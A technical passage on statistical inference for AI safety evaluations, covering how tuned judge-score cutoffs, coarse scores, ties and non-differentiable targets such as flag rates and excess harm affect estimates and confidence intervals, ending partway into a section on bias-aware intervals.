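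Suppose testers want to flag as many outputs as possible while flagging at most 5% of the benign calibration sample. In the benign population, 2% of outputs score 5 and another 3% score 4, so flagging both scores would flag exactly 5%. About 56% of calibration samples of size 400 contain at most 20 outputs that score 4 or 5, and in those cases the testers flag both scores. In the other 44%, they flag only the 5s. If 30% of the tested model's outputs score 4 or 5 and 12% score 5, the reported flag rate will be near 30% or near 12%, depending on which benign outputs were in the calibration sample. A normal confidence interval around either rate lies far from the other.

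A larger calibration sample does not help here, because the benign share is exactly at the limit, but it does help when the share is some distance from the limit. If 4% of benign outputs score 4 or 5, a sample of 400 leads to the stricter cutoff about one time in eight, and a sample of 2,000 about one time in a hundred. Once the choice of level is practically certain, tuning the cutoff adds almost no variance. The error from tuning a coarse cutoff is therefore either close to zero or very large.

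The bound in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* allows for tied scores, so it still controls the benign flag rate when the judge scores on a rubric. But that rate may be well below 5%, and the tested model's flag rate still jumps. A bootstrap that recomputes the cutoff can reveal the problem, because the resampled flag rates form two separate clusters. The same check is worth running on a judge that returns decimals between 0 and 1 if it uses only a few distinct values.

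The simplest fix is to choose the level in advance and report the benign flag rate at that level with its own confidence interval. Testers can also report the tested model's rate at both neighbouring levels. A third option is to flag borderline outputs at random. If 2% of benign outputs score 5 and 6% score 4, flagging every 5 and a random half of the 4s gives a benign flag rate of 5%. The flag rate then changes gradually with the calibration data, and the ratio of the two populations' shares at level 4 replaces the density ratio. Random flags are hard to defend for individual outputs, so this method suits a summary statistic better than a filter.

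### Cutoffs tuned for agreement with raters

Testers who have human labels may prefer the cutoff that makes the judge's flags agree most often with the raters' verdicts. Let the judge's score S be the only feature, and suppose the harm probability γ0(t) rises with the score t. Raising the cutoff past an output removes its flag. On average, this improves agreement if the output's harm probability is below one half and reduces it if the probability is above one half, so agreement peaks at the score c* where γ0 crosses one half. The flag rate at c* is the rate above the cutoff, P(γ0(S) > 0.5).

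The peak is hard to locate because agreement is nearly flat around it. A cutoff at distance d from c* loses about f·γ0′·d² in agreement, where f is the density of the labelled outputs' scores at c* and γ0′ is the slope of the harm probability there. Against this stands the noise in comparing the two cutoffs. Only the outputs with scores between them matter, about n·f·d of the n labelled outputs, and each one shifts the measured agreement up or down by 1/n. The noise therefore has a standard deviation of √(f·d/n). For small d it exceeds the loss, and the data cannot distinguish the two cutoffs. The two are equal when

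d = (1/(n·f·γ0′²))^(1/3).

The error in the cutoff shrinks like n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times at the usual n^(−1/2) rate. *Cube Root Asymptotics* (Kim and Pollard, 1990) proves this rate for a broad class of estimators that maximise a discontinuous criterion. It also shows that the limiting distribution is that of the point where a Gaussian process reaches its maximum, which is not normal. *Asymptotics in Empirical Risk Minimization* (Mohammadi and van de Geer, 2005) applies the result to classification cutoffs and sketches the balancing argument above.

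With 300 labelled outputs, f = 1 and γ0′ = 2, the formula gives d = 0.09, and the cutoff's standard deviation under the limiting distribution is about half of that, 0.05. An error of that size lowers agreement by only about half a percentage point, because the loss depends on the square of the error, but it affects the flag rate much more. If the tested model's scores have a density of 0.8 near the cutoff, the flag rate moves by about 4 points, compared with a binomial standard error of 1 point for a rate of 30% on 2,000 outputs.

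*Optimal Third Root Asymptotic Bounds in the Statistical Estimation of Thresholds* (Merkl and Mohammadi, 2007) shows that no estimator improves on the cube-root rate in general if the score densities of the two classes have only one continuous derivative. Mohammadi and van de Geer find that the error shrinks faster, like 1/n, if the label probability γ0 jumps past one half at the cutoff, as it would for a judge that separates the two classes sharply. If γ0 is flat where it crosses one half, the rate is slower than n^(−1/3).

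### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

Resampling the labelled outputs and choosing the cutoff again each time does not give a valid interval for c*. Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2020) explain why in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics*. In the population, the agreement curve is a smooth parabola near its peak. The bootstrap uses the observed sample in place of the population, and in the sample the curve is a step function. At distances of order n^(−1/3) from the peak, the irregularities in the steps are as large as the curvature of the parabola, so the resampled cutoffs scatter around a peak of the wrong shape.

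In their simulations with 1,000 observations, nominal 95% intervals from the ordinary bootstrap contained the true value about 64% of the time. Drawing much smaller resamples raised coverage to almost 100% but made the intervals more than three times as long. The estimated quantity was a coefficient in a binary-choice model, but the theory also covers classification cutoffs.

Their repair keeps full-size resamples and corrects the shape of the resampled agreement curve. For a single cutoff, the analyst finds ĉ and estimates the curvature H of the agreement curve at its peak. In each resample, the analyst subtracts the original sample's agreement curve from the resampled one, which leaves only noise, and then subtracts the parabola ½H(c − ĉ)². The cutoff that maximises the result is one bootstrap draw, and the spread of the draws around ĉ gives the interval. With a data-driven estimate of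 the curvature, coverage ranged from 94.0% to 95.7%.

### Smoothing the search for the cutoff

An older approach changes the criterion itself. Horowitz (1992), in *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, considers a model that predicts a yes-or-no choice from the sign of a weighted sum of features, with weights chosen to make as many predictions as possible correct. A judge's cutoff is a simple case in which the weighted sum is S − c. Horowitz replaces the indicator with a smooth function K that rises from 0 to 1. For a cutoff, the testers would maximise

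(1/n)·Σ (2Y_i − 1)·K((S_i − c)/h),

where h is the bandwidth. If K is the logistic sigmoid, the steepness is s = 1/h.

The smoothed criterion is differentiable, so setting its derivative to zero gives an ordinary estimating equation. Only the roughly n·h outputs within about h of the cutoff affect the derivative, so the variance of the estimated cutoff is of order 1/(n·h). Smoothing also shifts the criterion's peak by order h^r, where r measures how smooth the densities and the label probability are. Balancing the two errors gives h of order n^(−1/(2r+1)) and an error of order n^(−r/(2r+1)). For r = 2 the error is of order n^(−2/5), which is better than n^(−1/3), and the rate approaches n^(−1/2) as r grows. Values of r above 2 improve the rate only if K has a special shape, which the logistic sigmoid lacks.

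The smoothed estimator is asymptotically normal, but at the best bandwidth its bias is as large as its standard error. The usual remedy is undersmoothing, which means choosing a smaller bandwidth so that the bias becomes negligible. Horowitz (1996), in *Bootstrap Critical Values for Tests Based on the Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator*, gives the conditions, which for r = 2 allow only a narrow range: the bandwidth has to shrink faster than n^(−1/5) but more slowly than about n^(−1/4). The normal approximation can also be poor at realistic sample sizes. The bootstrap works here because the criterion is now smooth, and in Horowitz's simulations, bootstrap critical values removed nearly all of the error that the normal approximation caused in the tests.

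Stronger assumptions can restore the full root-n rate. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the indicator with a concave function that has no bandwidth to choose, such as the one used in logistic regression. It proves root-n convergence to a normal distribution when the features satisfy certain symmetry-like conditions. For a single judge score, the analogous method would be to fit a logistic regression of the label on the score and set the cutoff where the fitted probability is one half. This estimate converges to the correct cutoff if the logistic curve has the right shape, but otherwise it can converge to the wrong one.

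*Semiparametric Joint Inference for Sensitivity and Specificity at the Youden-Optimal Cut-Off* (2026) makes a similar trade for the cutoff that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. It assumes a parametric form for the ratio of the two score densities and derives a joint normal distribution for the two rates that accounts for error in the cutoff.

### Choosing the cutoff on separate data

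Most testers can avoid all of this by tuning the cutoff on one set of outputs, freezing it, and computing the rate on another. The binomial interval is then valid whether the cutoff came from a quantile, a search for the best agreement or a guess, and even if the scores are coarse.

Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *ObjexMT*, test whether language models can infer the hidden goal of a multi-turn jailbreak. A judge scores how similar each inferred goal is to the true one. Two experts labelled 300 items, and the researchers tried every cutoff from 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01, keeping the one with the highest F1, a combined measure of precision and recall. They then applied that cutoff, 0.66, unchanged to 2,817 dialogues per model. The best model reached an accuracy of 61.2%, with a 95% interval from 59.4% to 63.0%.

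That interval comes from resampling the dialogues with the cutoff held at 0.66, so it describes accuracy at that cutoff only. The 300 labelled items are also not fully separate from the test dialogues, because both came from the same three data sets. At most about a tenth of the dialogues can overlap, so the effect on the interval is probably small. The reported F1 of 0.891 is a little optimistic because the researchers measured it on the same items they used to choose the cutoff.

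Separate labels can also support a guarantee about the judge's errors. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) puts a cutoff on the judge's uncertainty. Above the cutoff, the judge searches the web for evidence and, if still uncertain, passes the case to a human. The paper tunes the cutoff on held-out human labels so that, with high probability over the calibration data, the error rate among the cases the judge decides stays below a chosen limit. This guarantee does not require the cutoff to be close to any ideal value.

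Splitting the data reduces precision only slightly when the target is a flag rate, because the outputs being counted need no human labels. It reduces precision more for gated harm, which needs labels in both parts. Setting aside 500 of 2,000 labels for tuning widens the final interval by about 15%. Testers could swap the two parts and average the results, but the average would mix rates at two different cutoffs.

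The main drawback is that the interval does not include the uncertainty from tuning the cutoff. This is harmless if a deployed filter uses that exact cutoff, or if testers compare several models with the same frozen judge and cutoff. It matters when two laboratories each tune their own cutoff. In the example with 300 labels, if two laboratories tuned independently and then scored the same outputs, the difference between their flag rates would have a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, although each would report a margin of error of only 2 points. They can remove this difference by agreeing on one cutoff before either counts any flags.

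## Why an estimated function inside an indicator breaks the usual correction

Testers can freeze a judge and a cutoff, but they must estimate the true harm probability γ0 because they never observe it. The error in a tuned cutoff is a single number, whereas the error in an estimate of γ0 can differ for every kind of output. To cancel such errors to first order, an orthogonal score must include the derivative of the target with respect to the whole function γ0. This derivative is well behaved for excess harm but not for the rate above the cutoff.

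### The Gateaux derivative

Let θ(γ) be the value the target takes when a function γ replaces γ0, and let h(x) be a pattern of errors, with one value for each x. The Gateaux derivative of θ at γ0 in the direction h is

lim [θ(γ0 + t·h) − θ(γ0)]/t as t → 0.

The derivative measures how fast the target changes as a small multiple t of the error h is added to the estimate. For the human harm rate E[γ(X)], it is E[h(X)]. The limit that defines the derivative must be the same whether t approaches zero from above or below. If the two limits exist but differ, the target has only directional derivatives.

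If an output's harm probability is exactly c, its contribution to excess harm, max(γ − c, 0), is 0. Adding an error h > 0, scaled by t, changes the contribution to max(t·h, 0). Dividing this change by t gives h when t is positive and 0 when t is negative, so the right and left derivatives at t = 0 differ and the function has a kink there. Park makes the same calculation for the gain from treating a person whose expected benefit is exactly zero.

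The output's contribution to the rate above the cutoff is the indicator that γ exceeds c. For any positive t, the indicator changes from 0 to 1, so the quotient is 1/t, which grows without limit as t approaches 0. For negative t, the quotient is 0. The jump therefore has no finite slope on one side, whereas a kink has two finite slopes that differ. *The Markup falsification Adaptative Set* (2026), a paper on statistical inference for bounds, makes the same distinction between its example with a kink, which is directionally differentiable, and the indicator, which is not directionally differentiable at its boundary.

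### One output and the population average

Averaging over outputs can remove a kink or jump in each output's contribution. In Park's example, the expected benefit of a treatment is normally distributed across people, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average gain from treating only those who benefit is μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ), where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. This formula has no kink in μ or σ, although each person's contribution has one.

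The running example behaves the same way. If every harm probability rises by δ, excess harm becomes (0.5 + δ)⁴/4 and the rate above the cutoff becomes (0.5 + δ)³. Both are smooth at δ = 0, with slopes of 0.125 and 0.75. With δ = 0.02, excess harm rises from 1.56 to 1.83 percentage points and the rate rises from 12.5% to 14.1%.

A uniform shift is a single number, so correcting for it is no harder than correcting for a tuned cutoff. But the weight in an orthogonal score has to work for every pattern of errors at once.

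### The interior and the boundary

*Inference on Welfare and Value Functionals under Optimal Treatment Assignment* computes the derivative for an arbitrary error. The calculation is for treatment policies, but it also applies to harm rates if γ0(x) − c replaces a person's expected benefit.

Both targets are integrals over the region where γ0 exceeds c. An error in γ changes the quantity inside the integral and also moves the edge of the region. The Leibniz rule of calculus separates the two effects. In one dimension, for an integrand G_t(x) and a region from a_t to b_t, it is

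d/dt ∫ G_t(x) dx = ∫ (∂G_t/∂t) dx + G_t(b_t)·(db_t/dt) − G_t(a_t)·(da_t/dt).

The integral on the right is the interior term. The other two terms make up the boundary term, which multiplies the integrand at each edge by that edge's speed.

To apply the rule to the running example, let X be a single feature distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, such as an output's percentile rank on the judge's score. The harm probability γ0(x) = 1 − (1 − x)^(1/3) then has the Beta(1,3) distribution used so far. It crosses the cutoff of 0.5 at x = 0.875, where its slope is 4/3, and stays above the cutoff from there to x = 1.

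Suppose the estimate is γ0 + t·h. The lower edge a_t now lies where γ0(a_t) + t·h(a_t) = 0.5. Differentiating this equation at t = 0 gives the speed of the edge:

da_t/dt = −h(0.875)/(4/3) = −0.75·h(0.875).

If the estimate is too high at the edge, the edge moves left and the region grows. The upper edge stays at 1.

For excess harm, the integrand is γ0(x) + t·h(x) − 0.5. Its derivative in t is h(x), and at the lower edge it equals zero. The boundary term is therefore zero times the speed of the edge, which leaves

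derivative of excess harm = ∫ h(x) dx from 0.875 to 1.

For the rate above the cutoff, the integrand is the constant 1. Its derivative is zero, so the interior term vanishes, but the integrand is not zero at the edge:

derivative of the rate = 0.75·h(0.875).

The first of these derivatives integrates the error over an eighth of all outputs, while the second depends on the error at only one point. For a uniform error h = 1, they equal 0.125 and 0.75, which match the slopes above.

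### Why the rate has no Riesz representer

For these targets, the weight in the orthogonal score is the Riesz representer of the derivative. This representer exists only if an error that is small in root-mean-square terms always has a small effect. We can test the two derivatives with an error that equals 1 on a window of width w centred at 0.875 and 0 elsewhere.

| Width w | Root-mean-square size of the error | Derivative of excess harm | Derivative of the rate |
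|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.316 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.001 | 0.0316 | 0.0005 | 0.75 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00316 | 0.000005 | 0.75 |

As the window narrows, the derivative of excess harm shrinks faster than the root-mean-square error. For any error pattern h, this derivative is at most √0.125, or about 0.35, times the root-mean-square error. But the derivative of the rate stays at 0.75 while the root-mean-square error shrinks toward zero, so their ratio is unbounded and the rate has no Riesz representer.

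For excess harm, the representer is the indicator that γ0(X) exceeds c. If every output in the sample has a human label, the orthogonal score simplifies:

max(γ(X) − c, 0) + 1(γ(X) > c)·(Y − γ(X)) = 1(γ(X) > c)·(Y − c).

The corrected estimate assigns each output its label minus c if the output appears to exceed the cutoff and zero otherwise, then averages these values over all outputs. If the estimated probabilities are 0.02 too high everywhere, the plug-in estimate of excess harm is 1.83 points instead of 1.56. The corrected estimate is 1.55 points on average, because the only outputs it wrongly includes have harm probabilities between 0.48 and 0.50 and contribute almost nothing. With 2,000 labels the standard error is 0.39 points, so the remaining bias is negligible.

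No such formula exists for the rate. Each output's indicator has a derivative of zero unless the output is exactly at the cutoff, so a correction built from these derivatives is also zero and leaves the plug-in rate unchanged. But the true derivative of the rate is 0.75·h(0.875). For excess harm, differentiating output by output and then averaging is valid, because max(γ − c, 0) never changes faster than γ and, without ties, has an ordinary derivative for almost every output.

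Testers could try a weight concentrated near the edge, such as 0.75/w on a window of width w around 0.875 and zero outside it. This weight removes the effect of any error that is constant across the window. But the residuals are 0-or-1 labels minus a probability near one half, and multiplying them by large weights makes the estimate noisy. With 2,000 labels, the correction has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points for a window of 0.1 and 8.4 points for a window of 0.01, while the rate itself is only 12.5%. A wider window reduces this noise but does not cancel errors that vary within it.

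### Several features

With several features, the edge of the region is a curve or surface on which γ0(x) = c. The derivative of the rate above the cutoff becomes an integral over that surface,

∫ h(x)·f(x)/‖∇γ0(x)‖ over {x: γ0(x) = c},

where f is the density of the features and ‖∇γ0(x)‖ is the steepness of the harm probability. An error matters more where outputs are dense and less where γ0 is steep, because the same error then moves the edge a shorter distance. The surface has zero volume. If the features are continuous, a random sample almost surely contains no output exactly on it, so everything known about γ0 there comes from outputs nearby.

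The missing Riesz representer rules out the standard correction, but another estimator might still reach the root-n rate. In a companion paper, *Thin Sets Are Not Equally Thin*, Chen and Gao (2025) prove the stronger result that, for functions of limited smoothness, every estimator of a harm or pass rate like this one converges more slowly than root-n in the worst case. They also find the same kind of boundary integral in the problem behind the cube-root rate.

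Harm behind the ideal gate has both kinds of term. Its integrand is γ0(x), which equals c on the boundary and not zero, so in the running example its derivative is

∫ h(x) dx from 0.875 to 1, plus 0.375·h(0.875).

Subtracting c from the integrand removes the second term. A small change in how a safety metric is defined can therefore determine whether the usual correction works.

The positive result for excess harm also has conditions. *Inference on Welfare and Value Functionals under Optimal Treatment Assignment* proves root-n normality for plug-in estimators of the treatment version without smoothing. The theorem requires the largest error of the first-stage estimate over all x, not just its root-mean-square error, to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Whitehouse, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing*, consider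 this kind of requirement restrictive for off-the-shelf learners such as boosted trees and neural networks. The plug-in theorem also requires the steepness of the function to stay above some positive number along the boundary, which rules out flat stretches at the cutoff and therefore ties.

### Ties at the cutoff

In medicine, ties are common because a treatment may do nothing for some patients. A probability of exactly 0.5 also arises in pairwise comparisons, though it seems less natural for harm. Suppose Y equals 1 if a rater prefers the tested model's answer to a reference answer, and an output passes if the probability of this exceeds 0.5. When both models return the same text, such as a stock refusal, and raters see the answers in random order, the probability is exactly 0.5.

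Excess harm has a kink at every tied output, and the kinks all lie at the same place, so averaging cannot smooth them away. For a small positive t, the change in excess harm divided by t approaches

E[h(X)·1(γ0(X) > c)] + E[max(h(X), 0)·1(γ0(X) = c)].

*Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (Fang and Santos, 2014) derives a formula of this form for a test that compares two distributions. The second term comes from the ties. It includes only positive errors, so reversing the sign of h does not reverse the sign of the term. The derivative is therefore no longer linear in h, and no single weight can represent it. Ties cause a worse problem for the rate above the cutoff, because if 10% of outputs are tied, an arbitrarily small positive error raises the rate by ten percentage points.

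Suppose 10% of outputs form one group with a harm probability of exactly 0.5, while the other 90% follow the running example. Of 2,000 labelled outputs, about 200 belong to the group, so its estimated harm probability p̂ has a standard deviation of 0.035. The group's true contribution to excess harm is zero. The plug-in estimate, 0.1·max(p̂ − 0.5, 0), is zero about half the time and positive otherwise, so it averages 0.14 percentage points. This bias and the standard error both shrink like 1/√n, so more data doesn't make the bias negligible relative to the standard error.

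Luedtke and van der Laan (2016), in *Statistical inference for the mean outcome under a possibly non-unique optimal treatment*, show that, under mild regularity conditions, the average outcome under the best treatment rule is differentiable if and only if ties have probability zero or the outcomes of tied cases do not vary. Their example of the second case is a group that cannot catch the disease with or without treatment. That case cannot occur with yes-or-no labels and a cutoff c strictly between 0 and 1, because the labels of tied outputs have variance c(1 − c), which is positive.

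The orthogonal score fixes the bias, but its variance is unstable. Labels in the tied group average 0.5, so Y − 0.5 averages zero over fresh outputs whether or not the estimated gate selects the group. But the score's variance depends on whether the group is selected, and at any sample size, chance determines whether a new estimate puts the group above or below the cutoff.

This undermines ordinary cross-fitting. If testers learn the gate on one half of the data and evaluate it on the other, they get a valid interval, but it is about √2 times wider than one from a method that used all the data. Swapping the halves and averaging would normally recover the lost precision, but Luedtke and van der Laan explain why this fails with ties. Each half's gate depends on the labels in the other half, and since neither gate approaches a fixed limit, the two estimates remain dependent in a complicated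 way.

Their solution moves through the data in one direction. The analyst learns the gate on a first block, evaluates it on the next, learns it again on both, and continues to the end, weighting each term by the inverse of its estimated standard deviation. Each gate is fixed given the earlier data, and a central limit theorem for sequences of this kind gives the estimate a normal limiting distribution. The resulting interval shrinks at the root-n rate, even with ties, if the values of the estimated gates come close enough to the best achievable value.

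### What Hirano and Porter rule out

An interval that is valid despite a missing derivative seems to conflict with a known impossibility theorem. *Impossibility results for nondifferentiable functionals* (Hirano and Porter, 2012) shows that no sequence of estimators is locally asymptotically unbiased for a target that is not differentiable in the parameters of the data distribution. Local unbiasedness requires the bias to be negligible next to the standard error at every population within a distance of order 1/√n from the true one. With n observations, these populations cannot be reliably told apart.

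The simplest case makes the theorem plausible. Suppose we observe one normal variable Z, measured in standard errors, with unknown mean a and variance 1, and want to estimate max(a, 0). If an estimator T(Z) has a finite average for every a, that average is a smooth function of a, because changing a only shifts the bell curve over which T is averaged. The target has a kink at a = 0, so a smooth function cannot equal it everywhere, and every such estimator is biased for some a.

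Bias corrections have the same problem. The plug-in estimate max(Z, 0) has a bias of 0.40 standard errors at a = 0 and almost none at a = 2. An analyst could estimate the bias from Z, as a bootstrap correction does, and subtract it. At a = 0 this leaves a bias of 0.23, because Z is rarely close enough to zero for the estimated bias to reach 0.40. At a = 2 it overcorrects, leaving a bias of −0.03.

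The theorem also rules out locally α-quantile unbiased estimators, which fall on a given side of the truth with probability exactly α. An exact one-sided confidence limit is an estimator of this type. Conservative limits are still possible because their error probability only has to stay below the stated level. Hirano and Porter suggest one-sided quantile unbiasedness as a criterion, along with judging estimators by their worst local performance.

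The theorem also does not prevent an estimator from being unbiased at one fixed population, even one with ties. Luedtke and van der Laan achieve this, and they point out that their result is consistent with the theorem for this reason. The theorem does not apply to excess harm in the running example, because the harm probabilities there have a bounded density near the cutoff. Park notes that this kind of condition can restore differentiability.

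A guarantee at a fixed population does not ensure good coverage at nearby populations. *On Local Inference for Functionals of Ill-Posed Inverse Problems* (2026) considers asymptotically linear estimators, which behave in large samples like a simple average of one term per case. When differentiability fails, any such estimator has a bias of order 1/√n along some sequence of nearby populations, and the usual normal intervals cover the truth too rarely there. Testers cannot dismiss these populations as unrealistic, because their data do not rule them out.

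The size of the bias depends on how the labels are spread across groups. Suppose the group in the example above has a harm probability of 0.51 instead of 0.50. The estimated gate misses the group 39% of the time and then loses its contribution of 0.1 points, so the corrected estimate is too low by 0.04 points on average, which is negligible next to a standard error of nearly 0.5 points. Now suppose the same 10% of outputs form 25 groups, each with eight labels and a harm probability of 0.6. The gate selects a group only if at least five of its eight labels are harmful, so it misses each group 41% of the time. The average loss is 0.4 points, close to a full standard error, and all the errors have the same sign. The correction can therefore fail even without exact ties, if cases lie closer to the cutoff than the first-stage estimate can resolve.

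### Why the standard bootstrap fails

Resampling can fail where the target has no derivative, even though the analyst only recomputes the estimate on each resample. The lecture notes *Counterexamples to the Bootstrap* give an example in which the target is max(μ, 0) for a normal mean μ whose true value is zero. In units of the standard error, the estimation error has the distribution of max(Z, 0), where Z is standard normal, so the error is zero half the time and never negative.

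The bootstrap draws its resamples around the observed sample mean instead of zero. If that mean is one standard error below zero, the resampled estimate equals the original estimate 84% of the time instead of 50%. If it is one standard error above zero, half of the bootstrap errors are negative, although the true error is never negative. A larger sample does not help, because the distance between the sample mean and the kink at zero, measured in standard errors, stays random at every sample size.

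Fang and Santos show that this is the general pattern. Their theorem covers targets of the form φ(θ0), where φ is a known, directionally differentiable function, and assumes that the estimate of θ0 is asymptotically normal and that the bootstrap works for it. Under technical conditions, the standard bootstrap then works for φ(θ0) if and only if φ is fully differentiable at θ0. When φ is not fully differentiable there, the bootstrap still reproduces the noise in the estimate of θ0 correctly but gets the directional derivative wrong. The standard bootstrap is therefore inconsistent whenever the limiting distribution of the final estimate is not normal.

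Inconsistency can make intervals cover the truth too often as well as too rarely. Andrews (1997), in *A Simple Counterexample to the Bootstrap*, studied a normal mean that cannot be negative and found that two common bootstrap intervals cover the truth more often than their stated level when the true mean is zero. The direction of the error depends on the target and on how the analyst builds the interval, so testers cannot assume that the intervals will be conservative.

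Fang and Santos propose a repair that uses the bootstrap to draw the noise in the estimate of θ0, then applies a separate estimate of the directional derivative to each draw. In the example, this could mean checking whether the sample mean is within a few standard errors of zero and, if so, applying max(·, 0) to each bootstrap draw. The method suits excess harm when the features divide outputs into a modest number of groups, each with enough labels for a normal approximation. It does not apply directly to a harm probability learned from the full text of an output, because the theory requires the estimate of the whole function to have a limiting distribution, and estimates from flexible learners generally do not have one.

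## The sigmoid-smoothed estimator of excess harm

The repairs for a kinked target described so far either suit only a modest number of groups or refit the nuisance functions many times. Park instead smooths the kink, bounds the resulting error, and widens the confidence interval to allow for it. The October 2026 version of the paper gives an estimator, bounds on its two main errors, and an interval, without assuming anything about how many cases lie near the cutoff.

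### What the theorem covers

The paper's title refers to indicator functions in general, but its theorem concerns one target. Some people receive a treatment (D = 1) and others do not (D = 0), and Z collects their characteristics. Let γ1(z) and γ2(z) be the average outcomes with and without treatment for people with characteristics z, so that the expected benefit is τ(z) = γ1(z) − γ2(z). The target is

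θ0 = E[τ(Z)·1(τ(Z) > 0)],

the average gain from treating exactly those who benefit, compared with treating nobody.

An AI developer could face the same problem with a safety instruction that makes outputs safer on some prompts and less safe on others. If the developer adds the instruction to a random half of the prompts and Y equals 1 when the output is harmless, θ0 is the gain in the share of harmless outputs from using the instruction only where it helps.

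The integrand τ·1(τ > 0) is zero at the cutoff, like the integrand of excess harm. The theorem does not cover the share of people who benefit, P(τ(Z) > 0), which is the counterpart of the rate above the cutoff.

### Replacing the indicator with a sigmoid

Park replaces the indicator 1(t > 0) with the sigmoid

Λ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−s·t)),

so the integrand t·1(t > 0) becomes t·Λ(t). This function has a slope everywhere:

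q(t) = Λ(t) + s·t·Λ(t)(1 − Λ(t)).

The slope is close to 0 far below the cutoff, exactly ½ at the cutoff and close to 1 far above it. It slightly overshoots 1, reaching 1.10 at t = 2.4/s. Smoothing replaces the kink with a bend, which becomes tighter as the steepness s increases.

The average of the new integrand is the smoothed target. When s is close to zero, Λ is close to ½ for everyone, so the smoothed target is about half the average treatment effect. As s grows, the smoothed target rises toward θ0.

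### The steps of the estimator

For a given steepness, the procedure has five steps.

1. Split the data at random into folds. Park uses five.
2. For each fold, estimate γ1 and γ2 on the other folds, using treated cases for γ1 and untreated cases for γ2. The paper uses the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients, which sets many of them to zero.
3. For each case in the held-out fold, compute the estimated benefit τ̂ and the smoothed integrand τ̂·Λ(τ̂).
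4. Estimate the Riesz representers α1 and α2, one for each regression, on the other folds.
5. Add the weighted residual to each case's smoothed integrand and average the resulting scores over all cases. The standard error is the usual one for cross-fitting.

In the last step, a treated case has residual Y − γ̂1 with weight α̂1, and an untreated case has residual Y − γ̂2 with weight α̂2.

The representers have explicit formulas. If e(Z) is the probability of treatment, then

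α1 = q(τ(Z))·D/e(Z) and α2 = −q(τ(Z))·(1 − D)/(1 − e(Z)).

Analysts could insert estimates of τ and e, but dividing by a small estimated probability makes the weights erratic. Park instead uses the automatic method of Chernozhukov and colleagues. The analyst picks a dictionary, a long list of functions b1, …, bp of the features, and approximates the representer by a weighted sum of them with coefficients ρ1, …, ρp. The coefficients minimise

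−2·M̂′ρ + ρ′Ĝρ + 2λ·(|ρ1| + … + |ρp|).

The matrix Ĝ holds the average products of pairs of dictionary functions. M̂j measures how fast the average smoothed integrand changes as the analyst adds a small multiple of bj to the regression. By the definition of the Riesz representer, M̂j estimates the average of α0·bj. For every bj in the dictionary, the solution makes the sample average of α̂·bj match M̂j to within the penalty λ.

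For a nonlinear target, M̂ depends on a first-stage estimate. To keep that estimate separate from the cases over which M̂ averages, Chernozhukov and colleagues leave out a second fold. With five folds, each regression needs 15 fits, five that leave out one fold and ten that leave out two. The error in these fits also carries over into M̂, so λ must shrink more slowly than for a linear target.

### The curvature error

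Orthogonality removes the first-order effect of errors in γ̂1 and γ̂2. A second-order effect remains, and its size depends on how sharply the integrand bends. Let d be the error in the estimated benefit of one case. By Taylor's theorem, the remainder for that case is ½·d² times the second derivative of the integrand at some point between the true and the estimated benefit. The second derivative is

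s·Λ(t)(1 − Λ(t))·{2 + s·t·(1 − 2Λ(t))}.

It equals s/2 at the cutoff and is never larger than that in absolute value, so the average remainder is at most (s/4)·E[d²].

The error d is the difference between the errors of two regressions, and the square of a difference is at most twice the sum of the squares. Let r² be the sum of the two mean squared errors, so that r is the combined first-stage error. Then

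|curvature error| ≤ ½·s·r².

The n^(−1/4) requirement for nonlinear targets depends on a fixed bound on the second derivative. With the sigmoid, the bound grows with s, so Park keeps the curvature error as a separate term in the expansion of the estimator.

### The smoothing bias

The other error is the gap between the smoothed target and θ0. For a person with benefit t above zero, the original integrand exceeds the smoothed one by

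t − t/(1 + exp(−s·t)) = t/(1 + exp(s·t)).

For a person with negative t, the original integrand is zero and the smoothed one is slightly negative, and the gap has the same form with |t| in place of t. Substituting u = s·|t| gives

gap = (1/s)·u/(1 + exp(u)).

The fraction u/(1 + exp(u)) is zero at u = 0, peaks at 0.278 when u = 1.278, and then falls quickly toward zero. The smoothed target is therefore too low by at most 0.278/s:

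−0.278/s ≤ smoothing bias ≤ 0.

This bound needs no margin condition because it holds for each person, and therefore for any population. People with a benefit of exactly zero add nothing to the bias. The bias is largest when everyone is at a distance of 1.278/s from the cutoff, which is close enough that the sigmoid still differs noticeably from the indicator and far enough that this difference contributes substantially to the bias.

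That worst population changes with s. In any fixed population, almost everyone not exactly at the cutoff ends up many multiples of 1/s away from it as s grows, so the smoothing bias eventually becomes much smaller than 0.278/s. The bound guards against populations whose cases move toward the cutoff as fast as 1/s shrinks.

A downward bias in a measure of harm makes a model look safer than it is. Park suggests that a cautious policy maker may like the same bias in an estimate of the gain from a policy, since it avoids overstating that gain.

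### Choosing the steepness

A steeper sigmoid lowers the smoothing bias and raises the curvature error. Multiplying the two bounds gives

(½·s·r²)·(0.278/s) = 0.139·r²,

which does not depend on s. Whatever steepness the analyst chooses, the larger of the two bounds is at least √0.139·r, or 0.373r. The theory lets r shrink like n^(−d), with d between ¼ and ½, so r shrinks more slowly than the standard error. No choice of s can make both bounds negligible.

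The sum of the bounds is smallest when they are equal. Setting ½·s·r² = 0.278/s gives

s* = √(2·0.278)/r = 0.746/r.

Park reaches the same value by minimising an upper bound on the mean squared error. The bandwidth, 1/s*, is then about 1.3r, so the sigmoid should blur the cutoff over roughly the typical estimation error. At this steepness each bound is 0.373r and their sum is 0.746r.

The theorem puts these pieces together. Call the sum of the curvature error and the smoothing bias the drift. Under the paper's conditions, the quantity

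(θ̂ − θ0 − drift)/(standard error)

has approximately a standard normal distribution, and the drift lies between −0.746r and 0.373r. The range is lopsided because the smoothing bias is never positive. The estimate itself may approach θ0 only at the first-stage rate n^(−d). Whitehouse and colleagues, whose softmax smoother is equivalent for two treatments, obtain the root-n rate by adding a condition on the density near the cutoff.

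### Intervals that allow for bias

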